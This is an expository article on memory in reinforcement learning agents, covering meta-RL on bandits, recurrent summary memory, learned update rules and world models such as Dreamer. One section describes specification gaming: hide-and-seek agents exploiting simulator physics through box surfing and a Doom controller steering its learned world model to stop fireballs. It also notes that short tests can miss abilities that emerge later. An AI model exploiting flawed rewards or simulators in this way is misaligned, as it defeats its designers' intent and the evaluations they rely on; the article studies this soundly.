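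Most agents need the reward only during training. These agents also receive it as an input, because it is evidence about which task they are facing. When Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues removed that input, performance on their bandit tasks fell to chance. Duan and colleagues point out that this setup is a POMDP in which the task is the unobserved part. The network's hidden state therefore has to serve as a belief about the task.

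### Four pulls of a two-armed bandit

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers, or arms. Each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't observe, and otherwise pays 0. Suppose every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, as in both papers. If an arm has paid $s$ times in $n$ pulls, the best estimate of its probability is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. After another pull with reward $r$, the estimate $m$ becomes

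$$m' = m + \frac{r - m}{n+3}$$

This is a learning rule that moves the estimate towards the latest reward, by a third of the difference after the first pull, a quarter after the second, and so on. The network can apply it by keeping an estimate and a count for each arm in its hidden state. The table shows an agent that has four pulls in total.

| Pull | Arm chosen | Reward | New estimate for A | New estimate for B |
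|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Before pull 3 the estimates are equal, but B is the better choice because the agent has more to learn about it. If B gives a reward, its estimate rises to 0.67, and if it doesn't, the agent can go back to A at 0.50. The expected reward from the last two pulls is $0.5 + (0.5 \times 0.67 + 0.5 \times 0.50) \approx 1.08$. If the agent pulled A instead, a reward would raise A's estimate only to 0.60, so the expected total would be 1.05. If pull 2 had given a reward, A's estimate would have been 0.75 and the agent should have pulled A again. The choice at pull 3 depends on what happened at pull 2, although no weight has changed.

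Nobody programs this rule into the network. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if training reaches its optimum, the recurrent network behaves like the best possible policy for the bandits it trained on, with no further weight changes. Its hidden state need not store four separate numbers to do this.

The agent learns slowly in its weights, which hold what the tasks have in common, and quickly in its hidden state, which holds what it has found out about the current task. In the two-armed bandit experiment by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, the training algorithm adjusted the weights over 20,000 bandits with 100 pulls each, or two million pulls in total. The researchers then set the learning rate to zero, and the network still adapted to each new bandit within its 100 pulls. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026)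 also describes RL² as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state.

The fast procedure can differ from the algorithm that trained it. In one test, the payout probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and the agent had to infer the rate of change from its rewards. The researchers fitted a simple learning rule to the agent's choices and found a higher learning rate in the fast-changing episodes, where old evidence goes out of date sooner. The Sokoban network discussed later helps to examine the separate question of whether a learned procedure can also have a goal of its own.

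### Results against hand-designed algorithms

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with standard bandit algorithms. Thompson sampling draws a random guess of each arm's average reward from the current belief and pulls the arm with the highest guess. UCB1 adds a bonus to arms it has seldom tried. The Gittins index is the best possible method for an endless bandit with discounted rewards, though in practice one has to approximate it. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits.

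| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² did as well as the other algorithms over short runs, where those designed for long runs leave some room for improvement. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it did clearly worse than the Gittins index. When the researchers trained the same recurrent network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched the index's performance. The network's memory was therefore adequate, and the reinforcement learning that trained it was the bottleneck.

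On two-armed bandits, the DeepMind agents beat Thompson sampling and UCB but not the Gittins index. These results average the best five of 100 training settings. The agents' main advantage was on bandits with a pattern to exploit. In one of these, nine arms gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and an eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, with its exact reward identifying the arm that gave 5. The agent had five pulls. It learned to pull the eleventh arm first, for an average reward of 0.55, and then the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other arms one by one, and staying with the best if it turned up, would give an average total of 11.

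The same specialisation can be a weakness. Some agents were trained on two-armed bandits whose reward probabilities always summed to one. When tested on bandits with independent arms, they did worse than agents trained on independent arms, because the procedure they had learned relied on that relationship between the probabilities.

In a navigation task, Duan and colleagues gave their agent two attempts at each of many small mazes. In new mazes, its successful first attempts took 52.4 steps on average, and its successful second attempts took 39.1. In mazes larger than any in training, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8. The agent didn't improve with further attempts, and it sometimes searched again for a target it had already found. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the network's starting weights. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues report a similar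 experiment in which an LSTM agent took about 100 steps to reach a hidden goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory didn't get faster.

### A summary that the network rewrites

Many researchers now call this kind of adaptation in-context reinforcement learning, whether the memory is recurrent or a transformer's record of past steps. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, combine the two kinds of memory in a design called Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM). A transformer attends to a buffer of up to 32 recent steps and to a summary made of four vectors. When the buffer $X_b$ is full, the network writes a new summary from the old one and the buffer, then empties the buffer:

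$$Z_{b+1} = U_\theta(Z_b, X_b)$$

This is recurrence in steps of 32, and anything older than the buffer can reach the policy only through it.

The researchers trained agents on tasks of at most 500 steps and then ran them with frozen weights for 4,000 steps. In Key-to-Door, an agent searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a hidden door, over repeated attempts. In MazeRunner, it has to reach three goals in a maze with scrambled controls. The table gives the number of doors or goals reached per 500 steps. "Late" means the last 500 steps of a long run in the same room or maze.

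| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Doors, first 500 steps | Doors, late | Goals, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 249.9 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| Transformer with full record | 24.58 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Memo (keeps every summary) | 3.24 MB | 29.6 | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| RSM without a carried summary | 249.9 KB | 2.0 | 2.9 | 19.2 |

The GRU, an old design with about an eightieth of RSM's memory, came second on both long tasks among the memories that carried information throughout. RSM could hardly do Key-to-Door without its summary, so recurrence is essential there. Recurrence matters less in MazeRunner, where the current buffer already contains much of what the agent needs.

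These researchers also altered the memory, which the probe studies of OpenAI Five had not done. They replaced the summary in one Key-to-Door task with the summary from another, leaving the weights and buffer unchanged. On its next attempt, the agent visited the other task's key location first far more often than it otherwise would. It then completed fewer doors over the rest of the task than an agent whose summary had been cleared. This is strong evidence that the summary's content guides the agent's behaviour.

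### A learning rule discovered by machine

In RL², the learned procedure works inside the agent's memory, whereas DeepMind's DiscoRL is a separate neural network that changes the weights of other agents. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes its training. A large population of agents plays different games, and a shared "meta-network" determines how each agent updates its policy and predictions. The researchers estimate how well the agents perform after these updates and adjust the meta-network to improve that performance. The trained meta-network can then train new agents in new environments.

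They discovered Disco57 using 57 Atari games and Disco103 using a wider set of environments. They report that the rules beat or matched the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including some with environments not used in discovery. Gaspard (2026) notes in *GREMLIN* that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores, and that finding the best version of Disco57 took about 34 billion steps of play. In Gaspard's small test, agents trained with Disco103 beat DQN on two of six games (874 against 409 on Qbert, and 441 against 389 on Seaquest) and lost on the other four. Those agents had small networks and only 4 million steps of practice, so the test doesn't contradict the results at larger scale.

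Recurrence has a smaller role here. According to Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Disco103 has recurrent states that it carries from one update to the next. But what an agent learns about its game ends up mainly in the agent's weights. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses a similar division, with a frozen rule that contains a GRU and changes a small network's weights after every match. The word "frozen" therefore refers to different things:

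| System | Fixed during use | Changes during use |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | All weights | Hidden state |
| RSM | All weights | Buffer and summary |
| DiscoRL | The learning rule's weights | The agent's weights and the rule's internal state |

Luo and Li show that a fixed rule can have unexpected effects in a new setting. They used Disco103, a rule that comes from single-agent environments, to train agents that had to navigate together. The team's return rose by 1.07 in short training runs, but the partner's improvement hid the agent's decline. When the researchers paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before training.

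### What a frozen agent does later

An agent trained with meta-reinforcement learning may behave differently after release than it did in testing, even if its weights are frozen. In Key-to-Door, agents with a working memory found the door on about 15% of first attempts and more than 80% of ninth attempts. A test of first attempts would greatly underestimate what these agents can do, which is a serious error if the purpose is to rule out a dangerous ability. Early behaviour can also look worse than it is, as with the agent that began by pulling the arm with the lowest reward out of eleven.

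Longer tests help, but they only show how an agent performs up to the length tested. Over the first 500 steps of Key-to-Door, the four agents that carried information throughout scored between 27.4 and 29.6 doors. Late in the long test run, their scores ranged from 10.6 to 46.0. The early averages didn't indicate which agents would get worse.

Safety can also improve or worsen. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures reward and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour over successive episodes, with the weights fixed. With the paper's own method, SCARED, reward rose and cost fell as the agent gained experience. In one failing case, on a task called SafetyAnt, cost rose and reward fell. A test that stopped after the first episode would have missed both trends.

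One remedy is to clear the hidden state regularly, so that the agent never runs for longer than its developers tested it. Wang, Xue and colleagues measured the effect of wiping the memory at every new attempt on the same maze. Late in the run, wiping lowered RSM's score from 26.6 goals to 22.2 and the GRU's from 19.1 to 15.7, about a sixth in each case. It raised Memo's score from 1.8 to 22.2, because the accumulated memory had been harming performance. The transformer with a full record scored below 1 either way, so resets don't prevent every kind of decline.

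Resetting memory does more harm when the task depends on old information. Clearing RSM's summary each time the buffer filled removed the summary's benefit on every benchmark. On some tasks the agent then did much worse than one trained without a carried summary, because it had not learned to manage with the buffer alone. A reset also makes the agent explore again. The eleven-armed bandit agent would give up 4.45 points each time to find an arm it had already identified, and a robot might repeat risky movements.

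When the room changed during a long Key-to-Door run, RSM completed a door in 34% of the new rooms, compared with 72% for the version without a carried summary. Outdated information probably misdirected RSM's search, so a reset when the room changed might have helped, but in practice an operator may not notice the change. The version without a summary did better here, but it couldn't reuse what it found.

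Other safeguards leave the memory in place. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a safety shield to an agent trained with SCARED, to limit unsafe behaviour while the agent adapts. If DiscoRL is still training an agent, clearing a hidden state wouldn't undo what the agent has learned. The operator would have to restore earlier copies of both the agent's weights and the rule's internal state.

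## Agents trained in simulators, and the simulator flaws they exploit

Clearing an agent's memory does not remove behaviour that training has built into its weights. Unwanted behaviour can come from the simulator in which the agent trained. Reinforcement learning needs so much practice that most of it takes place in simulation, and training strengthens whatever earns reward there, including moves that work only because the simulator contains a mistake. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, through a flaw in the reward or the environment. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the reward in training was correct, but the agent pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

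OpenAI trained its robot hand in a physics simulator that programmers wrote. A world model instead learns to simulate an environment from recordings. Many world models are recurrent, because predicting the next moment often requires information from earlier ones.

### Six strategies for hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an arena with boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place so that the other team couldn't move them.

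Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody received any reward. After that, each hider received 1 point per step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for going too far outside the arena. They received no points for using boxes or ramps.

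Each agent observed only what was in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. An attention layer combined the visible objects and passed the result to an LSTM with 256 units. All agents shared the same weights but had separate hidden states. OpenAI trained them through self-play with PPO, sending errors back through the LSTM for only ten steps. During training, the value function received the full state of the game. When the researchers limited it to what the agents observed, the agents never got beyond the third strategy in the table below. The figure for the last strategy comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others from Baker and colleagues.

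| Strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build a fort from boxes and walls and lock it | About 25 million |
| Seekers push a ramp against the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort ("box surfing") | About 380 million |
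| Hiders lock every box before building the fort | About 458 million |

The policy had only 1.6 million weights, but in the standard set-up the agents needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach the fourth strategy, which took 34 hours. Reaching the last strategy required 458 million games, or about 110 billion steps.

### Riding a box

Box surfing was possible because agents in the simulator could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were standing on the ground. If an agent stood on a box while gripping it, the box moved with the agent. The hiders had locked the ramps, but the seekers could still climb them. The seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the fort.

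The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last strategy to emerge. The simulator had contained the flaw since the first game, but seekers had little reason to use it while they could push a ramp to the fort. A test after 110 million games would probably have found no surfing. If agents have not exploited a flaw partway through training, that is therefore only weak evidence that the simulator has none.

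Baker and colleagues also report that hiders ran away from the arena while shielding themselves with boxes. Packt Hub lists two more exploits from OpenAI's announcement: hiders used the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers used ramps to launch themselves into the air. OpenAI wrote that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

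In one variant of the game, the agents found a solution that the designers hadn't expected, which satisfied the reward completely without exploiting any error in the physics. The seekers' only task was to collect food, and the hiders lost points whenever the seekers collected any. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. After about 70 billion steps, the hiders had instead learned to push the seekers, who couldn't move during the preparation phase, into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Different penalties for going near the arena's walls changed the details of the strategy and the training time, but the hiders still trapped the seekers.

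Randomising the arena didn't prevent box surfing, and may even have encouraged it. All six strategies appeared in arenas with random walls, but only two appeared when there were no walls, one agent per team, and fixed boxes and starting positions. The faulty movement rule was the same in every arena, so the agents could rely on it.

The researchers did not train agents without the LSTM, so the experiment provides little evidence about the role of memory. They did test whether agents could find a box, lock it and return to where they had started. After extra training on this task, agents taken from the last stage of hide-and-seek did 20% better than agents from the first. In another test, an agent watched six boxes disappear behind walls, and the researchers used a probe of its hidden state to predict how many had gone each way. The probe did slightly worse with hide-and-seek agents than with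 agents trained only to explore. Memory probably helps an agent find its way back to a box or a fort, but surfing depends on the movement rule, which an agent without memory could also exploit.

### A game generated by a recurrent network

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, replaced the programmed simulator with a learned one. Their test was a version of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. The system has three parts:

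- A compressor with 4.4 million weights turns each image into 64 numbers, $z_t$.
- A predictor with 1.7 million weights, built around an LSTM, takes the current $z_t$, the player's action and its own hidden state. It outputs probabilities for the next $z_{t+1}$ and for the player's death.
- A controller with only 1,088 weights chooses the action. It multiplies $z_t$ and the LSTM's hidden state by a matrix of weights and adds a constant.

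Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. They trained the compressor on the images and then the predictor on the resulting sequences, both without reward. They trained the controller with an evolutionary method that tries 64 sets of weights at a time and generates new sets from the best-scoring ones.

In a separate car-racing task, they trained the controller in the real game and tested what the predictor's memory added. A controller that received only $z_t$ scored 632 on average and wobbled on the track. One that also received the predictor's hidden state averaged 906, above the 900 needed to solve the task. The next section describes a test of whether the predictor has to be trained at all to provide this benefit.

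For Doom, the controller trained entirely inside the predictor, never in the real game. At each step, the predictor received an action, sampled the next moment from its predicted probabilities, and used it as its next input. The simulated game ended when the predicted probability of death rose above 50%.

In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving a certain way. These movements did not work on the monsters in the actual game. The predictor was only an approximation learned from random play, so some sequences of actions led it to states in which its predictions were wrong.

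The controller also received the LSTM's entire hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Evolution could therefore find weights that let the controller steer the LSTM towards states with no fireballs.

### Why randomness reduced the cheating

Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the simulated game more random. The predictor outputs a mixture of possible next moments, each with its own probability. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, makes these probabilities more or less equal. The usual method raises each one to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

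$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

For example, suppose the predictor gives a 10% probability that a monster will fire. At $\tau = 1$ the simulated monster fires 10% of the time, and at $\tau = 1.3$ about 16%. At $\tau = 0.5$ it fires about 1% of the time, and at $\tau = 0.1$ about three times in ten billion.

The table gives the average number of steps that controllers survived in the simulated game and then in the real one, with the standard deviation.

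| Temperature in training | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired, no matter what the controller did, so almost any behaviour earned a near-perfect score. The controller didn't need to find a clever exploit, and it learned nothing useful. As a result, it did slightly worse than random play in the real game.

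Higher temperatures brought the fireballs back. They probably also made the simulator harder to manipulate, since a trick that needs a precise sequence of hidden states fails if each step contains a random change. The controller had to learn to dodge in a harder game than the real one, much like the robot hand in its randomised simulations. Too much randomness made the game too hard to learn from, and at a temperature of 1.30 the score in the real game fell again, although it also varied less from game to game.

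The controllers with the highest simulated scores did worst in the real game, so anyone choosing the temperature by simulated score alone would have picked the worst setting. Finding the best setting required testing the controllers there.

### Dreamer: practising in a model that keeps learning

Random play was enough to show the predictor most of what happens in this simple Doom game. In larger environments, an agent has to become skilled before it can reach most situations, so Ha and Schmidhuber expected that the world model would need new data as the agent improved. The Dreamer agents work this way. The third version, DreamerV3, appeared in *Nature* in Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model, whose main parts are:

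$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{encoder:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\\
\text{prediction:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{reward:}\quad & \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $f$ is a GRU, which updates the hidden state $h_t$ after each action. The encoder combines $h_t$ with the new input $x_t$, such as an image, to produce a compact description $z_t$. The model also learns to predict $z_t$ without using the image, and this prediction is $\hat z_t$. Other parts reconstruct the image and predict whether the episode continues. Once the predictions are good enough, the model can run without images by using $\hat z_t$ in place of $z_t$.

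The policy learns from these image-free sequences, which the researchers call imagination. Each sequence starts from a moment in a recorded game. The policy chooses an action, and the world model predicts the next description and the reward. This repeats for 16 steps, after which a value function estimates the rest of the return, as in OpenAI Five. A policy gradient then adjusts the policy. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, the 16 steps carry only about 5% of the total weight in the return, so the agent relies mostly on the value function to account for the long-term effects of its actions.

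Meanwhile, the agent keeps playing in the real environment, and the world model trains on the new recordings. If the policy has learned to exploit an error in the model, its next games will produce data that contradict the model's wrong predictions.

DreamerV3 outperformed PPO in all eight groups of tasks it was tested on, using the same settings throughout. The groups contained more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. Its best-known result is collecting diamonds in Minecraft, a game set in a randomly generated world of blocks. To reach a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a series of tools, and find and smelt iron. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones and had no human examples to copy. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, and each run took nine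 days on a single graphics processor. An earlier system, VPT, learned from recordings of human play and used 720 processors for nine days.

The researchers simplified the game by letting the agent craft an item with a single command and break blocks within a few steps instead of several hundred. An untrained agent choosing randomly among the 25 possible actions would have a probability of about $10^{-560}$ of holding the right button for 400 steps in a row. The result shows long-term exploration in an easier version of Minecraft. Other algorithms the researchers ran in the same version reached the iron pickaxe but never a diamond.

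OpenAI Five's LSTM learned what to store largely from reward, whereas Dreamer's memory learns mainly from prediction. When researchers blocked either the reward and value signals or the image-reconstruction signal from shaping Dreamer's world model, they found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Dreamer's memory can therefore hold facts that have not yet helped the agent earn reward.

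### Successors without the recurrent network

Several later world models keep this training method but replace the GRU. *TransDreamer*, an early attempt with a transformer, performed about as well as DreamerV2, according to *DreamFormer* (2026). Of two newer models described in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), TWISTER uses a transformer and R2I uses a structured state-space model, another type of network for long sequences. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) reports that on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows about two hours of play per game, transformer world models have outperformed other methods that don't search ahead.

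*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that uses a transformer with 2 billion weights. It learned Minecraft entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. In 1,000 hour-long episodes with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. A large vision-language model trained to imitate the same recordings made the pickaxe in 11% of episodes. We can't tell from these figures whether a transformer is better than DreamerV3's GRU, because the two agents had different controls and training data.

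The researchers also had a person play inside several world models. In Dreamer 4's model, the player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model bases its predictions on only the last 9.6 seconds, a cut-off that a recurrent model doesn't have. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes changed for no reason.

Dreamer 4 can't correct its world model by playing new games, so it needs another safeguard against the policy exploiting the model's errors. Its training penalises the policy for moving away from the human behaviour in the recordings, much as AlphaStar's did. This keeps the policy closer to situations the recordings cover, but also makes it harder to discover strategies that no human player used.

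### Strong agents with weak world models

An agent can succeed in the real game even if its world model is inaccurate. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents the usual way, with regular new data from the game. They then froze each finished world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. The table gives their Pong scores, where −21 is the lowest possible.

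| Agent | World model | Original agent | New policy from frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Recurrent | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| TWISTER | Transformer | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| STORM | Transformer | 18.7 | −21.0 |
| Simulus | RetNet | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| DIAMOND | Diffusion | 19.7 | −9.6 |

RetNet is a relative of the transformer, and a diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. All five new policies lost badly in the real game. When the researchers had an outside policy play inside the frozen models, the ball sometimes vanished or changed direction in mid-air. The games had looked consistent when the original policies played, so watching an agent play inside its own world model may not reveal these errors.

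The original DreamerV3 agent did worst at Pong, but this is poor evidence against recurrence, since each agent comes from a single training run on a small amount of data. The drop after freezing is more informative because it occurred in every type of model, so it evidently doesn't depend on whether the world model is recurrent. For each of the four agents tested, the new policies did worse than the originals on 22 to 26 of the 26 Atari games.

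Lu and colleagues suggest that the world model needs to be accurate only near what the current policy does, as long as new data keep correcting it. To test this, they froze the models partway through training and let the policies continue to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER got worse by a smaller amount, and Simulus did not get worse. Regular correction is therefore only part of the explanation. Giving the ball extra weight when training the models on recorded games improved policies in four of the five, but none came close to a perfect score.

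### Built-in and learned flaws

A flaw in a hand-built simulator comes from a fixed rule that a programmer can change. Box surfing, for example, works in every arena, but a programmer who notices it can remove it by allowing agents to push themselves only when they are on the ground. A learned simulator has no such rule to correct, because its errors are spread over situations that were rare in its data, and the policy can move into those situations as it learns. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) reports that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. Some learned simulators, such as Dreamer's, also predict the reward, so the agent can exploit errors in the reward as well as in the physics. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the two sources of error together affect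 an agent's return.

Errors in a learned simulator also build up, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If every step has an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, about 85% of 16-step sequences will be free of serious mistakes, compared with about 3.5% of 333-step sequences. This is one reason to keep imagined sequences short.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how far such errors can be avoided. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the real rules $T$, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its return in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies for which

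$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi),$$

so that the policy that looks better in simulation is worse in reality. The paper proves that if policies can vary continuously, such a pair always exists unless the simulator ranks all policies exactly as reality does or one of the two gives every policy the same return. The reason is that some small change to a policy will otherwise raise its return in one and lower it in the other. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies doesn't help. The same theorem covers a wrong reward function in an accurate environment, so the mathematics treats the two problems alike here.

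The theorem doesn't say that training will find such a pair, or that the difference will be large. For large differences, the paper derives a safe horizon:

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the simulator's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent's horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most $H$, one policy can't be better than another by more than $\varepsilon$ in the simulator and worse by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, $H$ is 11 steps. DreamerV3's discount factor gives a horizon of about 333 steps, so $\delta$ would have to be below about 0.000009 for the same $\varepsilon$. A model of a complex game is unlikely to be that accurate everywhere. But this is a worst-case guarantee for small, fully observed environments, and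 an agent can do well without it, as DreamerV3 did.

In practice, short planning horizons and frequent correction seem to help prevent agents from exploiting flaws in their world models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that uses its world model to plan a few steps ahead and replans at every step. When the task was to swing up a simulated two-part pendulum, the agent's predicted and actual returns differed little, which suggests that it wasn't exploiting the model. The researchers checked this in detail on only one task.

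A simple test for exploits in a learned simulator is to compare an agent's score there with its score in the real environment. In Doom, the agent scored 2,086 in the simulator and 193 in the actual game, which made the problem obvious. This test wasn't possible in hide-and-seek, because the flawed simulator was the only environment the agents had. Box surfing earned real points there and showed up in the statistics only as a slight increase in how far boxes moved, so someone had to watch the games to see what the seekers were doing.

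## How much the recurrent memory contributes

The hide-and-seek agents had an LSTM, but riding a box didn't require one. Most of the systems described so far contain a recurrent network and perform well, but few of the experiments removed the network to measure what it added. Several studies from 2026 make closer comparisons, mostly on small tasks. They suggest that some memory is often essential, but that training the memory itself matters less than one would expect.

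### An LSTM agent in Craftax

Craftax is a survival game that researchers use as a benchmark. The player gathers resources, makes tools and armour, and fights through nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies. Each of the 67 achievements earns a reward the first time the player unlocks it in an episode. In November 2025, *Multi-Agent Craftax* reported that the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward. Ten months later, *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) presented an agent with a return of 162, or 71% of the maximum. The agent was an LSTM policy with 14 million parameters, trained from scratch with PPO for 20 billion steps.

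*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) had already used PPO with a recurrent network on Craftax-Classic, an easier version of the game, and got its best results that way. Cornelisse's work stands out more for the amount of training. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) followed the benchmark's original paper and trained Craftax agents for 1 billion steps, a twentieth of what Cornelisse used. Faster software has made such long runs practical. According to *Craftax* (2024), the game runs 169 times faster than Crafter, one of the games it builds on. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0*, a reinforcement learning library, trains small LSTM agents on arcade games at about 10 billion steps an hour.

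Cornelisse's analysis of the game helps explain why practice matters so much. An untrained network played 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each. It entered the dungeon in about 0.4% of them and never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements. An agent has to master the easy achievements before it is likely to reach the harder ones. According to Cornelisse, the two main difficulties are planning far ahead and working out which earlier actions led to a reward in episodes that can last 100,000 steps. A memory could help with both, but neither is mainly a problem of storing facts.

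Even after 10 billion steps of training on Craftax-Classic, a PPO agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) collected a diamond in only 35% of episodes. Crediting the 71% score to either the LSTM or the longer training therefore requires a comparison that changes one of them at a time.

Ordinary Craftax is also a poor test of memory, because the screen shows what the player is carrying. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) hides this inventory and uses an agent that receives the full information to estimate the best possible score with perfect memory. On this harder version, *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* replaced an agent's GRU with a unitary network, whose update keeps the hidden state at a constant magnitude so that old information doesn't fade. The paper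 reports up to two to three times the reward in this game and in RockSample, where a rover must combine many noisy measurements. The rest of the agent's design stayed the same, so the type of memory can matter a great deal when a task depends on memory.

### A memory that nobody trained

An untrained recurrent network can help an agent by carrying information forward, and training can improve what it carries. Researchers can separate these effects by freezing the network at its random starting weights and training only the layers around it.

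Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing agent did much better when it received a trained predictor's hidden state. Tallec and colleagues later repeated the experiment with an untrained predictor, and Wang and colleagues report in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* that performance rose by only 1.16%. The controller evidently benefited from a record of recent events, whether or not the predictor could predict. An untrained predictor couldn't work in the Doom experiment, because there the predictor had to generate the game itself.

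Wang and colleagues tested the idea more widely with two recurrent networks, a GRU and a linear recurrent unit (LRU). They froze the recurrent weights and trained the image encoder, the output layers and a small "mixer" layer after each recurrent layer. In one set-up, they trained 332,000 of the 1.12 million weights.

A random memory can work because different histories usually leave different hidden states, and the later layers can learn which differences matter. Wang and colleagues construct a simple GRU in which one number in the hidden state follows the rule

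$$v_t = \tfrac{1}{2}v_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(o_t)$$

A linear recurrent unit (LRU) multiplies each number in its hidden state by a fixed factor at every step. A factor of 0.5 would halve the influence of each observation at every step, leaving about a thousandth of it after ten. For a signal to survive a long delay, the factor must be close to 1, as must the value of an LSTM's forget gate. Even a frozen memory therefore depends on its designers, who choose the range of its starting values.

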